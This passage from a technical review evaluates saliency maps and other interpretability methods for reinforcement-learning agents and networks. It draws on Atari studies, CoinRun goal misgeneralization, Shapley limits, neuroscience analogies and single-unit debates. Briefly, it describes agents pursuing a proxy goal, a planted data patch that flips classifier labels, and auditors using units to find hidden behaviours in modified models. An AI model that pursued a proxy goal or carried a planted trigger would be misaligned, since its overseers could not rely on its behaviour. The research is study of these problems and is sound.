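| Value, random pixels | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random pixels | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

Occlusion, which covers one square of the frame at a time, did best on value when both the squares and the starting frame were black. With random pixels, it did worse than a random ranking. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random ranking beat every method on advantage when random pixels were used. Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and tuned the methods on the insertion test itself, so these results were not due to careless settings.

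Much of the difference came from whether the map and the test used the same kind of perturbation. Switching occlusion from black to grey squares raised its value score with random pixels from 0.54 to 2.98, but lowered its scores with black frames to about the level of a random ranking. Likewise, a map made with Gaussian noise would probably have an advantage in a test that also uses Gaussian noise.

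A map also depends on which output it explains. Most methods regularly highlighted the displayed game score, but none of the SARFA maps the researchers examined did. Both results may be right, because the score helps a lot in judging how well the game is going but little in choosing the next action.

In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that explanations of agents should match the reward rather than the action. Steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid an oncoming car equally well, so a map of what produced exactly 0.12 may highlight irrelevant details. They look instead for the parts of a frame that the policy needs to earn the same reward. However, reward depends on the world as well as the policy, and a feature can change the steering without changing the reward. To find what makes a car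 brake, it is still better to use the difference between logits as the response.

### Randomising the weights

A map that shows what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each layer. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

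Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Judging by eye was misleading here. One method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the outline of a bird in the image was still visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the pattern of positive and negative values had lost all correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random.

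*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the task and the data. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure on ordinary photographs is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

When Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on their Atari agents, Greydanus and colleagues' blurring score depended little on the weights of the output layer, which most directly affects the choice of action. Replacing the blur with black circles barely changed this. Measuring the change in the chosen action's value, instead of the combined change in all the outputs, made the maps depend much more on the weights. This supports the earlier objection that the blurring score includes changes that don't affect the decision.

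Passing the test shows very little by itself. A map of random numbers computed from the network's weights would also pass.

### Planting a known cause

It is hard to grade a map without knowing the right answer. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, observe that Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps in only one experiment, in which they had inserted the important feature themselves. Maier and colleagues built an emulator of the Atari console whose workings are fully known and which supplies approximate gradients. The emulator could show whether an explanation method correctly traces a joystick movement to the pixels it changes. But only the console's workings are known, so the emulator doesn't provide the right answer for a neural network that plays the games.

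Borji and Lin planted causes in image classifiers by altering the training data. They put a small x-shaped patch in the top-left corner of half the zeros in a set of handwritten digits and relabelled those images as ones. In a second data set, they put a different patch on half the eights and relabelled them as nines. The trained networks classified clean digits almost perfectly but misclassified all the patched ones. In both cases, the averages of white noise had a strong spot where the patch had been. A similar experiment on small colour photographs, with patched birds labelled as cats, also revealed the patch.

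For the digits, Borji and Lin also averaged the gradient of the classification loss over the training images. The result showed a slight trace at the patch's location, fainter than in the noise average. This suggests that noise can reveal a planted cause that barely shows in average gradients, but the comparison isn't fair. Gradients from different images can cancel, as the opposite contrasts of pedestrians did, and the loss isn't the logit difference that would separate a zero from a one. The comparison also had no numerical score and didn't include SmoothGrad.

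*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger benchmark for image models, consisting of 130 object detectors with 18 types of planted dependency. Each combines an ordinary detector with a second one that checks for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If the bird is present but the beach is not, the combined model reduces its score by a known factor.

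Li and colleagues used these models to test an automated investigator. The investigator is a language model that proposes an explanation, generates images with and without the suspected attribute, and revises the explanation if the scores don't match its predictions. On ordinary models, it found that a detector for autonomous driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. For such a detector, a map that highlights the road markings under a pedestrian's feet could be correct, even though it might look like an error.

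### Changing the state of the game

Most saliency methods change pixels, but people usually use the maps to draw conclusions about objects and goals. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers draw these conclusions. Across 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, and the others only described what it focused on. Only three of the 46 had further experimental support, and for one of these the support was more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

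Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own in versions of Atari games that let an experimenter set the position of every object. The game itself draws the resulting frames, whereas blurring or masking usually produces frames that could never occur. Repositioning an object can still change more than intended. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

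The first hypothesis was that an agent playing Breakout aims at tunnels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and opening a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top layers. The area around a tunnel was highly salient, which suggested the hypothesis. If it is correct, a tunnel should stay salient when it moves. But saliency weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. The pattern also changed when they reflected the whole scene, including the ball and paddle.

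This is evidence that the agent doesn't generally aim at tunnels, but it doesn't show that the map was wrong about the network. The agent may have learned something about bricks in one part of the screen, and if so, a faithful map should change when the bricks move.

The second hypothesis was that an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, used the displayed score as a guide to where it was on a memorised route. The score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, or making it count down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times and compared the first 1,000 steps. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it did in the normal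 game. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

The map correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing the score affected the agent's play. But the amount of saliency gave almost no indication of how much a particular change would harm that play, and it couldn't show whether the agent was following a memorised route.

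Near enemies looked more salient during play, which suggested the third hypothesis, that the agent avoids enemies by noticing those close to it. That impression was mostly mistaken, since only one of the five enemies had a highly significant correlation in that direction in 1,000 recorded frames (−0.275 between distance and saliency). When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, all the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039 and none was significant.

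Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" for suggesting hypotheses, which experiments then have to test. They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned to recognise, and what behaviour should result.

Saliency maps can predict which changes to the image will affect an agent. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up saliency over each object and compared agents trained with four algorithms. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with two of the algorithms and about 20% with the other two. Changing the bricks' colour made the first group fail almost completely and hardly affected the second. Changes to the score display and the wall, which received little saliency, had no measurable effect on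 any agent. Three other saliency methods gave the same difference between the groups.

Beylier and colleagues also trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls. In trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't alter this preference. So object-level saliency can be a good guide to which experiment to run. It is less reliable as a measure of how much an object matters, since 20% of the saliency on the bricks corresponded to almost no loss when they changed colour. (Recolouring also leaves the bricks' positions intact, so those agents may still have used them.)

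### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. An agent that seeks coins and one that just runs to the right do equally well on these levels. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

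The success rate on the new levels can hide this, because an agent on its way to the right may hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimate. Across 950 images, it was much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. A gradient map of the value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The map only suggested that the agent valued the end of the level even without the coin, while the comparison of images with and without the coin established it.

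Even a correct map of the value estimate would have been misleading about the agent's actions. The estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it should have stopped there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept going right and passed through it all 114 times. The agent had apparently learned a policy of moving right, even though its value estimate had come to favour the wall.

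Adding pixel noise to a training frame would make the coin's pixels and the wall's vary independently, so an action-triggered average could show whether the coin or the wall affects the next action in that frame. But the agent also runs right when neither is in the frame, and the map might then show only the obstacles that make the agent jump. To find out where the agent is heading, the experimenter has to move the coin and let the agent play.

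Breaking the correlation during training changes what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins throughout the level. One agent's map therefore can't be used for another agent trained on slightly different levels.

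### Shapley values and a proof of their limits

A feature's Shapley value is how much revealing it changes the output, averaged over every order in which the features can be revealed one by one. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) apply Shapley values separately to an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and the agent's predictions of the outcome. This separation is useful because an agent's behaviour and its value estimate can depend on different things, as they did in CoinRun.

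The result depends heavily on how the calculation fills in the features not yet revealed. For a recorded driving frame with both a pedestrian and a lit dashboard light, the policy that brakes only for the light has an expected braking probability of 0.19 before either feature is revealed, which is its overall braking rate on the 100 frames. The probability is 1 once both are revealed.

If the calculation fills in the light from recorded frames that also contain a pedestrian, revealing the pedestrian raises the expected probability to 18/19, or 0.95. The Shapley values are then

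$$\phi_P=\tfrac12\left[(0.95-0.19)+(1-1)\right]=0.38,\qquad \phi_L=\tfrac12\left[(1-0.19)+(1-0.95)\right]=0.43$$

so the pedestrian gets almost as much credit as the light, although the policy ignores pedestrians. If the calculation draws each hidden feature independently of the others, revealing the pedestrian changes nothing. The pedestrian then gets 0 and the light gets 0.81. This is the same difference as between averaging recorded frames and averaging noise.

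*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a broader limit, which applies even with independent draws. Methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values, may do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model's output would change if a feature changed. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each.

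Suppose two policies each have a single input $x$, and their brake logits are $x$ and $3x-2x^2$. Both logits are 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at the current observation $x=1$, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 for both policies. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises the first logit and lowers the second. Adding small noise around $x=1$ would reveal these slopes of 1 and −1, but not that setting $x$ to 0 lowers both logits by 1. Neither the score nor the slope is a general measure of importance, and the right one to use depends on the change the experimenter wants to predict.

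Results for language models are similar. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, on 116 internal features by intervening on them and measuring the effects. In one of its two set-ups, the correlation between SHAP scores and measured effects was 0.26 for size and about zero (−0.05) for direction. The weights of a linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

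### The same tests on noise-based maps

Because the noise is random, an action-triggered average supports, without any further test, the causal claim that adding the resulting pattern to the same frames makes the policy more likely to brake. This claim is about pixels, so it doesn't establish that the policy brakes for pedestrians, even if the pattern covers a pedestrian exactly.

Suppose a pedestrian in pale clothes stands in the middle of a frame. One policy brakes for pedestrians anywhere in the frame, while another brakes when the middle of the frame is bright. Brightening the pedestrian's clothes raises both policies' brake logits, so their maps for this frame could be nearly identical. A tester could tell the policies apart by moving the pedestrian to one side, which would stop only the second policy from braking, or by replacing the pedestrian with a white bin, which would stop only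 the first.

The other tests need small adjustments. For the weight test, the experimenter should average only the noise, because an average of the noisy frames contains the base frame whatever the network does. Noise made from pedestrian-like patterns should fail the test, because those patterns appear in any average. White noise has no such structure, but a random network can still respond to edges in the base frame, so the random network's map is a useful comparison.

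The fitted filter and curve should first predict the policy's responses to new noise, and then predict the effects of changes that the noise never produced, such as removing a pedestrian. A model that explains 90% of the variance on new noise but can't predict the effect of removing a pedestrian is faithful to the policy only on that kind of noise. The shuffling test for chance patterns can't show whether a map generalises beyond the noise.

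### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would apply every method to the same policies and the same response, with equal compute, and score them all against causes the experimenter knows.

1. Train a set of driving policies in a simulator, and add a small detector to each that raises the brake logit by a known amount when a cue appears. The detector should be differentiable, so that gradient methods have a fair chance.
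2. Vary the planted cause. It could be a bright square, a square that stands out from its surroundings whether it is lighter or darker, or two squares that count only together. Add a decoy that appears just as often and has no effect.
3. Train some further policies on data in which a cue coincides with hazards, as the dashboard light did. Check by switching the cue on and off whether each policy uses it.
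4. Choose the frames, the blocks of pixels and the logit difference before computing any maps.
5. Give each method the same number of runs, including those it spends on tuning.
6. Score the maps on new interventions that the simulator carries out, such as switching off a cue, repainting a car or moving a pedestrian.

With 576 blocks, a budget of 5,760 runs per frame would allow a linear fit to ten noisy frames per block. If a run with a gradient takes as much compute as three without one, SmoothGrad would get 1,920 samples. A second round should give the methods only the chosen actions, which would exclude gradients but not RISE or the action-triggered average. The comparison should also include a random map and an edge detector, because results from Huber and colleagues and from Adebayo and colleagues show how well these can appear to do.

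The first score would be how often a method ranks the planted cue among its top ten blocks, which a random map does 1.7% of the time if the cue fills one block. The second would be how often the method ranks the decoy in its top ten. The third would be the error in predicting the effect of each new intervention, using the method from the deletion example to turn maps into predictions. Half of the interventions should resemble the perturbations that one method uses, and half those of another, so that no method benefits from being tested only on interventions like its own.

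The number of policies matters more than the number of frames, because frames from one policy share its quirks. At a success rate near 80%, testing 20 policies gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too large to tell similar methods apart. Testing 100 policies reduces it to 4 points.

SmoothGrad and a linear fit to the noise should agree for a smooth logit. Both should miss the square that can be lighter or darker than its surroundings if their maps pool the two cases. It is harder to guess which method would best predict what happens when a pedestrian moves.

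We found no published comparison of action-triggered averages with saliency maps on a trained policy, though one may exist. Borji and Lin came closest with their planted patches, but they used image classifiers, did not give the methods equal computing budgets, and judged the maps by eye.

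## What a recovered filter does not say about mechanism

A fitted model can predict a policy's response to every possible input and still be wrong about how the network computes it. Take the same-sign policy, which acts when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive or both negative. Spike-triggered covariance (STC) finds their sum and difference, $u=(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. Because

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\left(u^2-v^2\right)$$

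the rule "act when $|u|$ is larger than $|v|$" produces exactly the same actions. The network might use either rule, or some third one, and no experiment that records only inputs and actions can tell which.

### Different filters, same responses

The general argument takes one line. Let the rows of a matrix $W$ be the policy's filters, so that its response is $f(Wx)$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

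$$f(Wx)=g(MWx),\qquad g(s)=f(M^{-1}s)$$

The mixed filters $MW$ therefore predict the same responses, provided the nonlinear function changes to match. With one filter, $M$ is a single number, so only the filter's scale is undetermined. With two or more, the data determine only the subspace, the set of all weighted sums of the true filters. The subspace is still useful because changing the input at right angles to it has no effect on the action. But Schwartz and colleagues warn against interpreting the filters themselves as mechanisms inside the cell.

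The filters these methods recover may not be the ones a system uses. One model neuron in sensory neuroscience squares each filter's output if it is positive, sets it to zero if it is negative, and adds up the results. A policy could work the same way with two detectors, one for pedestrians on the left ($x_1$) and one for pedestrians on the right ($x_2$). Averaging Gaussian inputs, weighted by the policy's response, gives (0.80, 0.80), which looks like one broad detector covering both sides. Spike-triggered covariance (STC) then finds the difference between left and right, along which the variance doubles from 1 to 2, but the policy contains neither this filter nor the broad one.

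Schwartz and colleagues also simulated a neuron with four such filters, each tuned to a different orientation. The spike-triggered average had no orientation and looked like a spot surrounded by a ring. A round blob in a brake-triggered average could likewise come from several edge detectors rather than a round filter. The procedure forced the other three recovered filters to be at right angles to the average and to one another.

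Plotting the response over the recovered plane can hint at which axes the network uses. In the pedestrian example, the lines of equal response are straight where one detector is active and circular where both are, and the borders between these regions lie along the true axes. Choosing those axes because they simplify the description is a guess about the network, though often a reasonable one. An experimenter with access to the weights can avoid this guess by reading the first layer's filters directly. Deeper units are harder to read because they combine those filters through further nonlinear steps and have no fixed list of pixel weights.

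The number of recovered filters is a lower bound on the number that matter, and it is not a count of the network's units. For example, a thousand units whose weight vectors all lie in one plane give at most two filters.

The labels "excitatory" and "suppressive" describe only the net change in the mean or variance. In the same-sign policy, the difference would usually be labelled "suppressive" because the variance along it falls. Yet a network could implement this policy with two units that each raise the probability of the action, one by detecting two positive inputs and the other by detecting two negative ones. A filter can also have both roles. In an example from Schwartz and colleagues, a filter drives the response and also contributes to the divisive gain control that limits it, but the analysis recovers only one filter, which is labelled excitatory.

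### What earlier spikes add to the average

A policy's own recent actions can add features to the average that have nothing to do with its decision rule. Suppose a game-playing policy receives a new Gaussian number at every step. Its rule is to fire whenever the current number is positive, regardless of earlier numbers, but the gun takes one step to reload.

| Steps included | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
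| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shots | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Shots after at least three steps without one | 0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| All shots, minus the mean over steps with a loaded gun | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row looks like a filter that responds to rapid alternation. The gun can fire only if it didn't fire one step earlier, which makes a negative number at that step more likely. This effect carries back through earlier steps. Waiting for a quiet period makes the problem worse, because a loaded gun fails to fire only when the numbers are negative. Subtracting the mean over all steps with a loaded gun removes the problem, as does recording the policy's logit at every step.

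*What causes a neuron to spike?* describes the same difficulty in a simulated neuron with a known filter. The neuron adds up its input current while the stored charge leaks away with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets to zero. The true filter therefore decays exponentially into the past, but the spike-triggered average has a different shape and decays at the wrong rate.

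One cause is the reset, which prevents input before the previous spike from affecting the next one. Each spike therefore has its own shortened filter, and the average mixes them. Another cause is that the voltage always crosses the threshold from below, so the last input tends to be large, as it was when the average included only the steps on which braking started. The number of significant directions STC finds grows with the amount of data, but none of them matches the exponential.

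Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall recovered the true filter in three steps:

1. They kept only isolated spikes, which followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence, so that the previous spike no longer had any influence.
2. They computed the covariance of the inputs before those spikes and found its eigenvectors.
3. They set aside every eigenvector with substantial weight between 65 and 45 milliseconds before the spike. The true filter has almost vanished by then, so any structure there comes from the silence.

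Of the two remaining eigenvectors, the first was the exponential filter and the second reflected the upward crossing, which accompanies every spike but does not help cause it. The discarded eigenvectors all had lowered variance, and many had sharp features just before the spike. An experimenter could easily mistake them for suppressive filters, although they neither cause nor prevent spikes. Subtracting the covariance of long silences, as in the gun example, would not have worked, because the input near the end of a silence differs from the input in the middle.

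The average also changes with the strength of the noise, even though the neuron's filter and threshold stay fixed. Changing the noise strength changes the gaps between spikes, which changes the mixture of shortened filters. So a change in a policy's map with the noise level is weak evidence that the policy has adapted to the noise.

### A neuron with known equations

In *Computation in a single neuron* (2002), Agüera y Arcas, Fairhall and Bialek applied the isolated-spike method to the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the ion channels that produce a spike. With a small constant current and some noise, the model fires in bursts. A rapid oscillation in the input starts a burst, but the timing of each later spike depends mostly on the spike before it. The input averaged over all spikes shows a long oscillation, most of which comes from the regular spacing of the spikes rather than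 from the stimulus.

For isolated spikes in a different regime, two directions captured up to 75% of the information that the input carries about spike timing. One resembled the spike-triggered average, and the other resembled its rate of change. A device that filters its input and spikes at a threshold also gives two directions of this kind, but the neuron did not match it. Such a device would lower the variance along the second direction, and in the neuron the variance rose. The inputs that triggered spikes also lay along a curve. To follow it, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues sorted the spikes into eight groups by the output of the average filter and computed a new average for each group. This captured about 90% of the information, at a finer time resolution.

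The equations have four variables, but the paper stresses that this number need not be related to the number of input directions that matter. A recurrent policy may likewise depend on a single filter despite having a large internal state, or follow a complicated rule despite having a small one. *Single neuron computation* derives a partial link between a neuron's dynamics and its filters. If the neuron behaves almost linearly below its threshold, the relevant filters come from its dynamics. The average is then typically a blend of those filters and their rates of change, so it isn't itself one of the neuron's filters.

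### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried a range of neuroscience methods on the processor in early Atari and Apple computers, which is larger than a simulated neuron and fully understood by engineers. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and treated three video games as the processor's behaviours.

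"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports disabling each transistor in a simulated processor in turn and checking whether each of three games still started. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which one game happens to need while starting up and another doesn't. A researcher might conclude from the results that some are "Donkey Kong transistors", but that would be wrong about their function, even though disabling them does stop the game from starting.

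Jonas and Kording also plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, although none of the five they displayed had any direct role in setting it. They suspect that transistor activity and brightness both varied with the stage of the game. Recorded driving frames have the same problem, and random inputs might have removed it here. The study did not test reverse correlation with noise, because the games ran without any input from a player.

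Some methods found real structure. One reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals and picked out the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The result explained little of how the processor computes, which the researchers already knew in detail.

How far the result applies elsewhere depends on the system and the question. Jonas and Kording concede that studying the tuning of individual parts may work better in brains if brain areas are more modular than the chip, but they doubt the areas are as uniform as they seem. Disabling a single neuron in a worm can change its behaviour. They also say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one operation at every step. An experimenter can create a similar condition by testing a policy on many frames that call for the same decision, such as whether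 to brake for a pedestrian ahead.

The study gives strong reason not to explain the network's internal workings from an action-triggered average, or from a list of units whose disabling stops the behaviour. It doesn't count against using the average to find which inputs change the action.

### Silencing and stimulating units

All the earlier calculations also work if the action is replaced with the activity of a unit inside the policy. One set of noisy inputs is enough to map every unit, because the experimenter can record all of them in the same run. These maps show what activates the units, but the experimenter has to change the units' activity to find out what effect they have.

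Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, disabled parts of an agent's policy network. The agent failed at its control task when the damage strongly disrupted the usual relation between the network's activity and its actions. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, stimulated units instead of disabling them. They chose units whose activity varied at the same frequencies as some aspect of the agent's movement, such as its turning rate. Stimulating these units let robots that had learned only to move forward perform other movements on command.

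Silencing shows whether the policy depends on a unit, and stimulation shows whether a unit can produce a behaviour. Neither shows whether a particular input affects behaviour through that unit. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that many neuroscientists want to answer this question, but that most of their tools are unsuited to it.

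Suppose a policy's brake logit is $2a+b+c$, where units $a$ and $b$ rise from 0 to 1 when a pedestrian appears and $c$ is always 4. With a pedestrian in view, silencing $c$ lowers the logit by 4, while silencing $a$ lowers it by only 2, even though $c$ plays no part in the response to pedestrians. In a mediation test, we show the policy a pedestrian while holding one unit at its empty-road value. Holding $a$ at 0 removes 2 of the 3 points that the pedestrian adds to the logit, and holding $c$ at 4 removes none.

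Silencing one unit at a time can miss units that matter, because if two units can each produce a behaviour alone, silencing either one has no effect. Silencing units in pairs would reveal this, but 512 units form 130,816 pairs. Driving a unit far beyond its usual range can also produce behaviour that the policy never produces through that unit by itself, so the stimulation should stay within the range the unit covers in ordinary episodes.

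With so many units to test, some will look meaningful by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses that did not correct for the number of brain regions tested found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, also give plausible explanations of untrained networks. An experimenter who finds a "pedestrian unit" should therefore run the same search on a policy with random weights and see whether its best unit looks just as good.

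### Are single units worth mapping?

For several years, many researchers thought individual units in large networks were mostly unsuitable for study because a unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading them across overlapping groups of units. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that learn to rewrite the units' activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

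Two works from 2026 challenge this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its own units as with the features of sparse autoencoders. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata argues that what looked like arbitrary mixing is mostly the gradual growth of a unit's job. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages come from preliminary checks and depend on how much weight weak activity gets and what qualifies as one job. Cammarata calls the account a working hypothesis.

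A triggered average shows which inputs activate a unit, but not what the unit contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both for units in a language model. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One unit promotes the word "John" both as the start of "John the Ripper", a program that cracks passwords, and as the name of a Gospel writer, yet an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention "John". Two inputs that seem unrelated may activate a unit because they call for the same output, just as a pedestrian and a red light both call for braking.

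Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, although most of those units have some recognisable connection to the fact. Silencing one unit at a time could therefore miss nearly everything involved in a decision.

The opposing evidence concerns how many units matter at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes units as sparse, predictable and easy to describe. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that the sparsity figures come from a single model. In that model, keeping only the most active 7.8% of units in the tested parts raised the prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many units each of 23 open models had to keep for the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in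 the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many units as the smallest for each token (a word or part of a word).

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Every unit might have a clear job while a single decision still depends on more units than anyone could follow. A description based on ordinary text, or on noise around ordinary driving frames, also may not hold in unfamiliar situations. One of the original reasons for studying networks' internal workings was to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

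Units can be useful even without a complete account of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that single units steer a language model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and help an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Single units are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Apart from Cammarata's work on image classifiers, these results all concern language models, and they may not carry over to a network that drives a car. But many driving and game-playing policies are small enough that an experimenter can map every unit and run the mediation test on each. A sensible way to start is with the action-triggered average and a concrete question, such as which units carry the dashboard light's influence on braking. The experimenter can then check the answer by holding those units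 at their light-off values and seeing whether the car still brakes when the light comes on.
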